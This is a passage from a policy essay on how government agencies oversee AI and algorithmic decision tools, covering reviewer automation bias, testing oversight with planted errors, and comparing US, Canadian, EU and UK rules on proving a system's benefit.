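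One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but let judges consider the score in sentencing because they could depart from it. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The Austrian court that overturned the ban on scoring job seekers similarly relied on advisers' authority to override the score. Neither argument shows that judges or advisers can tell when the score is wrong.

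When Green reviewed the evidence on how people use that authority, most of it was discouraging. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

The trials in Colorado and Los Angeles show that people can do better than this, which is consistent with Green's main proposal. Green accepts that better design may improve oversight, and wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of review works before they adopt a system. Both trials provide the kind of evidence Green asks for, whereas the court in *Loomis* ruled without it.

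The Colorado results do cast doubt on another of Green's claims. Green argues that if a system ignores something essential to the decision, the agency should change the system or stop using it, because people cannot reliably supply what is missing. The Colorado score ignored the allegation that social workers had to assess, so using the score properly included departing from it often. The social workers took the allegation into account well enough for children to benefit.

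### Burden and blame

Reviewing a system's output can be harder than the work it replaces. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, collected examples from American state and local government. Translators describe correcting AI translations as an extra layer of work. When Indiana replaced state caseworkers' interviews with online forms and a call centre, refusals of benefits rose by 50 percent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Shorey draws on news reports, published research and private meetings, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

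Automation can also take away the knowledge that makes a reviewer useful. New Hampshire has explored a chatbot that would question both sides in a disputed unemployment claim and write a summary for an official. An official who reads only the summary can't notice a hesitation or follow up a stray remark. They know only what the chatbot wrote down, so they lose the advantage that the Colorado social workers had, and the claimant is never heard by anyone who can decide the claim. In Nevada, a state official described its appeals tool as "somewhat of a training tool" because it finds laws that staff may not know, but staff who learn the law from the tool will struggle to notice when it gets the law wrong.

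Officials may still take the blame when the system fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had relied on it. The chief said the failure was "a horrible investigation", and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. The officers did investigate badly, but the chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, was responsible for using it at all. Even if only a human can be accountable for a decision, it is unfair to hold an official responsible without giving them the time, information and authority to decide differently.

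### How to tell whether the review is real

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that officials reject, is an obvious measure of whether they are really reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on testing software, points out that if the rate is zero and the system is known to make mistakes, nobody is reviewing. But a higher rate does little to show that officials are catching the mistakes. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong and officials override it 500 times. If only 100 of those overrides correct mistakes, the other 400 turn right decisions into wrong ones, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 800.

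Planted errors are a better test. The agency mixes recommendations it knows are wrong into the officials' ordinary workload, counts how many they catch, and corrects the ones they miss before anyone is affected. It should also include recommendations it knows are right, because an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Together, these cases give estimates of *d* and *f*, which will be rough unless there are many cases. For example, if officials catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower than 80 percent. Planted errors may also help keep officials alert.

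The time spent on each case can show that a review was too short to be thorough. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles files took 14 minutes per case, so court staff who spend four minutes cannot be checking everything as carefully. A long review time is weaker evidence of a careful check, since the official may have spent the time on something else.

Officials can also record their own decision before they see the system's. This prevents the output from influencing their first judgement and shows how often the two decisions differ. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. But officials then have to do all the work themselves, which loses most of the time the system would save, and people tend to dislike systems that force them to pay attention. An agency could limit the practice to a sample of cases.

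None of this helps if officials are reluctant to use their power to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should never harm an official's career, even where managers measure how many cases each person completes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In some cases, Allegheny County requires staff to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval before they can override its child-welfare score. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier than overriding it. Asking for a short reason whether staff accept or override the score would remove the difference in effort.

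Numbers alone can mislead, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining them with a close reading of individual cases. A checklist can confirm only that an official has the power to reject an output, and the staff in Los Angeles who approved all 92 requests had that power. Regulators may still be tempted to settle for a checklist because it is cheaper than either method. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that testing real reviewers takes expertise in running experiments, which a small agency may not have.

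## What do current rules require a government agency to prove?

The main rules on government AI in the United States, Canada, the European Union and Britain mostly require agencies to show that they are managing a system's risks. American and Canadian agencies must also state the benefit they expect, and British agencies must describe it to the public. None of the four regimes requires an agency to prove that a system will improve its decisions before adopting it. Few agencies will plant errors in their own caseload or pay for a randomised trial unless they are required to.

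A well-managed system can still be of little use. Even if an agency tested Colorado's drafting tool for bias, trained adjudicators to use it and gave claimants a way to appeal, the tool would save only four seconds per claim.

### Which systems the US memorandum covers

The main American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum binds federal agencies but not the states, so it does not apply to Nevada's appeals tool. It also excludes national security systems.

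Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. That is sensible, since wrong suggestions in the food-stamp experiment misled caseworkers who chose every answer themselves.

The memorandum lists uses that it presumes are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against public services, assessing the risk visa applicants pose and identifying criminal suspects. An agency can reject the presumption for a particular system if an official explains why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who oversees its use of AI.

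The presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency that thinks its system merely informs officials can argue that the presumption never applied. The presumption in the previous (2024) memorandum was harder to avoid. That memorandum also had "principal basis" in its definitions, but it presumed that a listed use was covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome.

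The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by humans, so the memorandum would not cover a federal version of Robodebt, however many people received false debts.

### From testing to signature

Suppose the Social Security Administration wants a language model to recommend whether to approve disability claims. The recommendation would be a principal basis for decisions about benefits, so the agency must complete several steps before using the system.

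The agency begins with a test that reflects the results it expects in real use. If it has no access to the model's code or data, it can send the model cases and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. The second method relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, direct costs, any savings and a schedule for reassessment. The assessment must state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", supported by "specific metrics or qualitative analysis".

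This is the closest the American rules come to requiring an agency to show that a system is useful. An agency cannot just say that the technology is modern, but it can offer an argument instead of a measurement. The memorandum sets no minimum benefit and no standard for how well the existing process must work in the comparison. A federal agency in the position of Colorado's could have cited its reviewers' preference for the model's questions over the ones the agency had originally sent, and would not have needed the randomised comparison, which found no gain.

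The 2024 memorandum barred agencies from using a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. The current memorandum requires agencies to stop using a system when they cannot properly reduce its risks, but it does not require them to stop using a safe system that does little good.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who must sign to accept the risk, but the reviewer cannot block the system. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the programme's results. That official has a strong reason to avoid a scandal, but may also have promised savings that depend on the system.

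Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes to the model or its data. This should catch the kind of unannounced update that Simpson and colleagues suspected. The agency must also train staff and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". If the system is not performing at "an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed, but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

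### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

Pilots are exempt from the usual practices without a waiver, though the agency should still apply them where practicable. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but the memorandum sets no maximum length or number of people. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and people should be able to opt out where possible. The exemption makes sense because an agency often cannot learn whether a system is useful without trying it. But the memorandum does not require the agency to measure anything during a pilot,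 so it can finish one knowing no more about the system's benefits than when it started.

Exempt uses are common. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet been deployed.

### What the public gets to see

Federal agencies also publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the form. For each use, the agency briefly describes the "expected benefits and positive outcomes". If a use is both high-impact and fully deployed, the agency must also answer nine questions about risk, most of them multiple choice. One is whether the agency has tested the system before deployment, but no question covers the test results or whether the expected benefits have appeared.

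Agencies often fail to answer even the question about expected benefits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the IRS did not explain how more than a quarter of them would benefit the agency. It also left out several tools that help build criminal cases, and had no process for checking that its AI spending served its wider goals. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

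### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for their high-impact systems or stop using them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their inventories before and after the deadline. The results varied widely:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
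|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the risk questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but had not completed the independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
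| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; had not met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that did not give risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, so they had no requirements to meet by the deadline. FedScoop found that few agencies had used a waiver. The Energy Department had used one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

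The Department of Veterans Affairs did the most work. It reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact AI uses for 2025, including those still in development (Government Executive, 2026). Its record shows that a large agency can complete the process, although the completed entries are based only on the department's own statement that it did what the memorandum requires.

The agencies that published no update include some whose systems can do the most harm. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching the photographs against a database. Before the deadline, FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not yet completed the required impact assessments.

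Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies first published most of these inventories in January, and Veterans Affairs and others later updated theirs, so the figure probably overstates the gaps that remained after those updates. An agency that left out information may still have done the work, but outsiders can't check.

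### Changing the label

An agency can also comply by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The 2025 inventory listed 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3 percent of the total. In 2024, the equivalent categories had 351 uses, or 16.5 percent of a much smaller total. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. The downgraded uses included a system that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency justified the downgrade by saying that the system's output was not a principal basis for a decision.

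Some downgrades are reasonable. The Energy Department's two were general-purpose Microsoft assistants, and an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision. Other downgrades are harder to assess. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled two of its nearly 450 uses high impact, compared with 23 percent of uses at Homeland Security, 36 percent at Justice and 59 percent at Veterans Affairs. HHS removed the label from a system that analyses data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. It did not answer questions about its inventory, so outsiders cannot tell whether it misclassified any uses.

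Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler argued that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more systems, including harmless ones such as the text recognition that Martin and colleagues want to keep free of heavy safeguards. But an agency that finds a system harmless could say so in a short assessment, which is better than never having to assess it.

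There is still pressure to interpret the "high-impact" category narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But the evidence on automation bias suggests that such support can change who gets the job.

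### After the deadline

M-25-21 appears to remain in force. The White House list of memoranda showed no replacement in July 2026, and a Homeland Security directive that took effect in September still refers to the memo's definition of high-impact AI. An order of 29 September directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), agencies do not have to reissue older documents, and the new term covers the same technologies for now.

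Homeland Security published its updated inventory in July, more than three months late, with over 50 high-impact uses at various stages of deployment. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the risk information it had published. In another case the department gave a reason, saying that a visa database served only as an advanced search function. It also upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact.

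Outside assessments disagree about how open DHS has been. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the January version of the inventory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department failed to meet even the government's minimal standards. Part of the difference is that GAO checked the inventory before the April deadline. An inventory with every required field filled in may still reveal little about how well a system works.

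Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have found gaps in the work behind the inventories. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes a review by the Treasury's inspector general of five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose its cases. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments made under older guidance. Four of the five had no records of data quality testing. The IRS promised to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to complete them or switch the systems off. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general found no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that the agency disputed that a fraud-detection pilot was one. Without such a process, the agency's earlier report that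 it had no high-impact uses is weak evidence that it had none.

Homeland Security's September directive also lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that the officer must document the reasons and cannot override the law or governmentwide policy, so M-25-21 would still apply. But critics quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* point out that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date.

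The memorandum is hard to enforce from outside the executive branch. Under its terms, it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue simply because an agency skipped the impact assessment. Congress, however, can demand documents and hold hearings. Jones Walker, an American law firm, expects the Congress that meets in January 2027 to look at how agencies decide what is high-impact (*AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies*, 2026).

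### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government is run. It applies to systems that make an administrative decision about a client or help an official make one. It has no "principal basis" test and includes rule-based software, so it would cover a Canadian system like Robodebt.

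Before using a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of about a hundred questions. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, from level I, where effects are minor, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

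The questionnaire asks why the department wants to automate, what clients need, how effective the system is likely to be and whether the department considered an alternative without automation. These questions address usefulness, but the department answers them with its own opinion. After launch, the directive requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives. A department could therefore have to reveal that a system isn't working, which the American inventory form never requires. However, the directive does not specify what comparison the department must make, and a poor result does not automatically end the system's use.

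A system at level II or above needs a peer review, and the department must publish the review or a summary of it before launch. The reviewer can be a university researcher or another outside expert, but can also work for the government. The head of the department must approve systems at level III, and the Treasury Board must approve those at level IV.

The requirements therefore depend on the system's level, which departments can partly control through the scoring. A department that reports enough safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, gets a 15 percent deduction from its risk score. A raw score of 55 percent would put a system at level III, but the deduction would bring it below 50 percent, to level II. A human would then no longer have to make the final decision, because of safeguards that the department itself reported. The deduction usefully encourages departments to add safeguards,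 but it would be safer to base the requirement for a human decision on the raw score, since consultation does not make a wrongful refusal less serious for the person refused.

Canada's immigration department placed a tool for sorting visitor visa applications at level II. The tool can automatically find straightforward applicants eligible but cannot refuse anyone, and officers handle the rest. This limits the harm to applicants, since a mistaken approval does not hurt them, although those the tool doesn't approve may wait longer.

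### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own system is both. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their purpose. In government, these include systems that:

- assess eligibility for essential public benefits, or grant, reduce, cancel or reclaim them
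- help police to evaluate evidence or estimate the risk that a person will offend
- help to examine visa and asylum applications or assess the risks posed by travellers
- help judges to research the facts and the law and apply one to the other.

A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an official. The provider makes that judgement and must document it. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt, so the Act would probably cover a welfare fraud score like Amsterdam's. It probably would not cover Estonia's automatic unemployment decisions, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, as the American memorandum does.

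The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data, keep technical records, and design the system to be suitably accurate and allow human oversight. Meeting the accuracy requirement is evidence that the system is capable, but not that it is useful. For most government uses, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval. The main exception is biometric identification, which sometimes requires an outside assessment.

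A public body that deploys such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, tell those affected that it is in use, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment describes who will be affected, what harm they could suffer and what the agency will do if that happens. It has no section on benefits, so there would be no obvious place in it for Hans de Zwart's objection that Amsterdam had not shown Smart Check was useful enough to justify the risk. EU data protection law partly fills the gap by requiring agencies to assess whether risky data processing is necessary and proportionate, since it is hard to argue that a system is necessary if it achieves nothing.

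The Act does require something close to proof of benefit in one case. Before police use live facial recognition in public places, they must weigh the harm that would occur without it against the consequences for people's rights. Normally, a court or independent authority must then authorise the use, after finding on objective evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. The Act doesn't apply the same principle to decisions about welfare benefits or asylum, though it could have.

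Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act earlier that year and postponed them to December 2027 for the uses on this list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems already in service by December 2027 into compliance. The Act's bans, including one on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, have applied since February 2025.

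### Britain's transparency records

Britain has no AI act. Its main rule specifically for government algorithms is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became compulsory for central government departments in 2024 and also applies to some other public bodies. A department must publish a record for any algorithmic tool, whether or not it uses AI, that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or deals with the public directly.

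The record covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses and how people can appeal. It also covers the tool's benefits, the process it replaced and the alternatives the department considered. These last entries give outsiders the right starting point for a comparison, but the department does not have to supply measurements, and nobody has to approve the claims in the record. The Treasury expects a business case with costs and benefits for new spending, but that is a condition for funding, and departments do not always publish it.

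Departments were slow to comply at first. In January 2025, nearly a year after the government had made the records compulsory, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published. Departments have published more since. They may also withhold information that would, for instance, help people evade fraud checks, which is the reason DWP gives for keeping some of its model's criteria secret.

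Ministers, the data protection regulator and the courts can stop a tool, but the standard itself gives nobody that power. In 2020, after campaigners began a legal challenge, the Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality. A published record can help such campaigners find out that a tool exists.

### The four regimes compared

The regimes differ most in what triggers them and in who can reject a system. Canada requires the most information about benefits, while the EU gives the strongest powers to bodies outside the agency. Data protection limits on automated decisions apply separately in the EU and Britain. Several proposals would add independent approval to rules like these.

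| | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canadian directive | EU AI Act | UK transparency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | System makes an administrative decision or helps an official make it | AI has a listed high-risk purpose and no exemption applies | Tool significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or deals with the public directly |
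| **Proof of benefit** | Expected benefit over the existing process, with no minimum | Expected benefit before use; information on effectiveness afterwards | None, except for live facial recognition by police | A description, with no evidence required |
| **Independent review** | A reviewer inside the agency | Peer review from level II, by an expert who may work for government | Usually none before use, because providers check themselves | None |
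| **Publication** | Inventory entry and summaries of waivers, but no test results | Impact assessment, peer review or summary, and information on effectiveness | Entry in an EU database, not public for police and migration | A record for each tool, with exemptions |
| **Power to stop** | The agency must stop non-compliant uses, but can waive the practices | Department head can refuse approval at level III, Treasury Board at level IV | National market surveillance authorities | None under the standard itself |

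## Who should judge whether a system is useful, and how much proof should they demand?

Under most current rules, the agency that wants an AI system also decides whether the system is useful. Some people think it should. Others would require a regulator to approve systems in advance, limit regulators to preventing harm, or let auditors and courts judge the results afterward.

### Four possible judges

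The agency knows the work well enough to judge whether a system is useful. In Colorado, the agency's own quality reviewers judged which questionnaires were worth sending, and an outsider would have struggled to do it. When a system fails, the agency also has to handle the appeals, and its head has to explain the failure to politicians. Agencies already redesign forms and retrain staff without proving the benefit to anyone, even though a confusing form can make people lose their benefits, just as bad software can. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, leave the choice to administrators but advise them to publish their test results and consider an outside audit.

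By the time an agency has good evidence about a system, it has often already paid for it and promised savings. The agency can also be held accountable for the results only if somebody measures them. Wisconsin, for example, scored pupils for more than a decade without recording what schools did with the scores.

Another model is drug regulation, under which a company generally cannot sell a new drug until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe and works. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, made an early case for treating software similarly in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), named after the US Food and Drug Administration. Under his proposal, no one could sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until developers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use and a new federal agency had approved them. Such a regulator would not save money by using the systems it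 judged. It would also review many trials and learn to recognize a bad one, which a county welfare office cannot do.

A regulator could judge a system without knowing the work it is used for, just as drug regulators judge the evidence from companies' trials without treating patients. The stronger objection to relying on a regulator is that a tool's usefulness varies from office to office much more than a drug's effect varies from hospital to hospital. Colorado's tool did not help experienced adjudicators, but it might help new recruits in a recession. A regulator is also biased toward delay, because it gets the blame if it approves a harmful system, but if it delays a good one, the claimants who would have been paid sooner never find out.

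On a third view, regulators should stop harmful systems and let elected governments judge usefulness. Whether a faster decision is worth a few more mistakes is partly a political question, and a regulator that could reject a system as not useful enough would be making policy. A useless but harmless tool wastes only money, which legislatures already control. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives this view some support by arguing that good performance does not by itself give a system authority. People also want to know who made the rules, what the reasons are and how to challenge a decision, and they can't learn those things from a regulator's finding that a system works.

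Judging harm separately from benefit makes sense for a translation tool but not for a fraud check. Investigating innocent people is acceptable only if the investigations find enough errors, so a regulator needs to know the benefit to decide whether the harm is acceptable.

Auditors and courts can wait for actual results, which are better evidence than forecasts, and they do not delay good systems. But their reviews come late, and courts mostly consider whether a system is lawful rather than whether it helps. Auditors also depend on the agency's records. No auditor could now establish whether Amsterdam's Smart Check worked better than the old process, because the city kept no comparison group.

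| Judge | Knowledge of the work | Independence | Speed | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | High | Low once it has paid for the system | Fast | Admitting a bad system |
| A regulator that must approve systems | Depends on the agency's evidence | High | Slow, especially if every new version needs approval | Blocking a good system |
| Elected government, with a regulator for harm | Low on the details | Low for the government's own programmes | Fast | Admitting a useless system |
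| Auditors and courts | Good if the agency kept records | High | Late | Leaving a bad system running |

### When is proof worth waiting for?

Suppose a tool has a 70 percent chance of preventing 2,000 wrong decisions a year and a 30 percent chance of causing 2,000 a year. The agency would use it for five years, and a six-month trial would show which it does.

If the agency runs the trial first and adopts the tool only if it works, it can expect to prevent

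0.7 × 2,000 × 4.5 = 6,300 wrong decisions

If it adopts the tool immediately and never checks, the figure is only 4,000. But if it adopts the tool immediately and would notice and withdraw a bad one after a year, the figure is

0.7 × 2,000 × 5 − 0.3 × 2,000 × 1 = 6,400

Waiting for the trial would then be slightly worse than going ahead without it. If a bad tool would stay in use for three years, about as long as Robodebt did, the figure falls to 5,200 and the trial is clearly better. With these numbers, the trial is worth the delay if a bad tool would otherwise stay in use for more than 14 months.

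Proof in advance matters more when failures take a long time to detect or stop. It matters most when money also cannot repair the harm, because simply comparing total harms and benefits means treating a mistake the tool causes as no worse than one it prevents. An agency that can notice and correct mistakes quickly needs less proof in advance.

These considerations favour dividing the job. The agency should gather the evidence, since it has the cases and the staff. For systems whose mistakes would be serious or slow to surface, somebody outside the agency should decide, before the system goes into use, whether the evidence is good enough. For other systems, the agency can decide, provided it keeps records an auditor can use.

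### What the system has to beat

Any judge needs a test to apply. Coglianese and Lai propose one in two parts, and the first is whether the agency meets four preconditions:

- It has the money, skills and computing power to build, test and oversee the system.
- It can define its goal precisely, including how much accuracy it would give up for fairness.
- It has enough relevant data.
- The data fit the people on whom it will use the system.

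If an agency meets these at least roughly, it should ask whether the system would improve on the status quo in how well it does the task, how it affects the people who deal with it, and its wider effects on society. The system need not be perfect, since a chatbot that sometimes fails may still be better than hours on hold. The agency should also consider how serious a mistake would be. Coglianese and Lai would let the post office misdirect a few more letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but would not make the same trade when looking for safety risks on oil rigs.

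They wrote about machine learning in 2022, and language models have since loosened two of the preconditions. An agency can now use a model without thousands of past cases to train it on, and can tell it to "be fair", an instruction no older system could have followed. But the agency still needs past cases to test the model, and it can't find out whether the model is fair unless it has defined fairness.

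The test's main weakness is that it uses the status quo as its baseline. A badly run office is easy to beat, as the comparison with Colorado's old questionnaires showed.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, has published a guide that corrects for this. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) tells agencies to start with a problem and list possible solutions, including some that involve no technology. An agency should then check whether AI is a realistic option and compare it with the others. To reduce fraud, for instance, an agency could require two-step identity checks, give reviewers better conventional software, or help applicants avoid mistakes. Virginia already requires its agencies to determine that AI is the best of several options before using it.

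Srinivasan and Laird judge whether AI is a realistic option by the evidence that it works for the intended use, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness and the risks. They treat a vendor's refusal to answer questions as a warning sign, even if the vendor cites trade secrets. They also tell agencies to be willing to abandon a system they have already paid for.

One of their warning signs is too broad. They say AI is ineffective at predicting social outcomes, including child abuse, and that an agency planning to use it for this should at least pause. An agency that stopped for that reason would not have run the Colorado child-protection trial, in which a risk score seems to have reduced injuries.

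### A procedure in seven stages

We can combine the two approaches into a procedure. Suppose a state wants a language model to recommend decisions on unemployment claims.

1. **Define the outcome.** The state chooses what it wants to improve, such as the share of claimants wrongly refused and the time it takes to reach a correct decision. It also writes down the smallest improvement that would justify the cost. "Claims processed per hour" is a poor choice, because a system can raise it by making hasty decisions.

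2. **Choose the baseline.** The state measures how its officials perform with their normal workload. It also picks the best alternative that doesn't use AI, such as a clearer form or a single screen for each file.

3. **Run the system on past cases.** Experienced staff decide a sample of old claims again, because the original decisions contain mistakes and would make a faulty answer key. The sample should include extra claims from people with unusual circumstances. This stage is cheap and can rule out a bad system, but it cannot show that a good one will help.

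4. **Run it beside officials.** The system produces recommendations on new claims, but officials decide without seeing them. Where the two disagree, a panel decides who was right without knowing which answer came from the system. Coglianese and Lai recommend running a system alongside officials like this before relying on it. It shows how the system copes with current claims, but not how officials will react to its advice.

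5. **Run a randomised trial.** Chance determines which claims officials decide with the system's help, and the state follows them through to any appeal. If officials get 17 percent of claims wrong, the state would need about 2,300 claims in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 14 percent. To detect a fall to 16 percent, it would need about 21,600. A large agency receives that many claims quickly, but somebody has to check the decisions, so the smallest improvement worth having largely determines the cost of the trial.

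6. **Introduce it gradually, with stopping rules.** Before launch, the state publishes the results that would make it stop, such as a rise in wrongful refusals above the baseline, and gives someone outside the project the power to enforce the rule. It keeps sending a random sample of claims through the old process. This preserves a comparison group and also keeps some officials in practice, in case the state has to switch the system off.

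7. **Retest when the model changes.** The contract requires the vendor to announce updates, and the state reruns the past cases after each one. It should also rerun them every month, in case an update goes unannounced. If the results shift noticeably, or officials start using the system for something new, the state returns to the earlier stages.

A state in the middle of a recession cannot wait for all this, but states can complete the first five stages while claims are low so that they have a tested system ready when claims surge.

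The procedure would be excessive for a program that reads scanned forms. The proof an agency needs should rise with the degree of delegation:

| What the system does | Proof needed before full use | Who accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Good results on the agency's own past cases | The agency |
| Selects cases for review | A comparison with the current method and a random sample, counting the value of errors found and the burden on people with correct claims | The agency, which publishes the results |
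| Recommends an outcome | A randomised trial that measures officials' final decisions | An independent body |
| Decides subject to review | The same trial, plus planted errors to show that reviewers catch mistakes | An independent body |
| Decides alone | A trial that follows what happens to people, with results for each group likely to be affected | An independent body, for a limited period |
| Runs the whole procedure | Proof for each decision and for the procedure from start to finish | An independent body, for a limited period |

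A system should move up or down the table depending on the stakes. One that can approve claims but not refuse them, like Canada's visa tool, needs less proof than one that selects people for investigations that suspend their payments. For software that applies a fixed rule, as in Estonia, checking the code and the accuracy of the registers could replace a trial.

### Food-stamp errors

American states are now choosing AI tools under pressure from penalties for food-stamp payment errors. The penalties begin in 2027 and will be 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of a state's benefits. According to Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026), only nine states had error rates below the 6 percent threshold in 2025, and a think tank estimates that at those rates the states would owe about $9 billion in total.

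Suppose a state pays out $2 billion in food stamps a year, and lowering its error rate enough to move down one step would save it $100 million. A $1 million tool is then worth buying even if it raises the chance of that saving by only one percentage point. The state has little financial reason to wait for proof that the tool works. The calculation also leaves out people who are wrongly refused because of the tool, since the error rate doesn't include them.

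The penalty has a reasonable purpose. Until now the federal government has paid for the benefits while states decided who got them, so states had little reason to prevent mistakes. The national error rate was 3.2 percent in 2013 and has exceeded 10 percent for four years in a row. Reason argues that the threat is already working, citing a survey in which states reported expanding staff training and quality checks as well as buying technology. Training and quality checks are the kind of alternative that Srinivasan and Laird want agencies to compare with AI.

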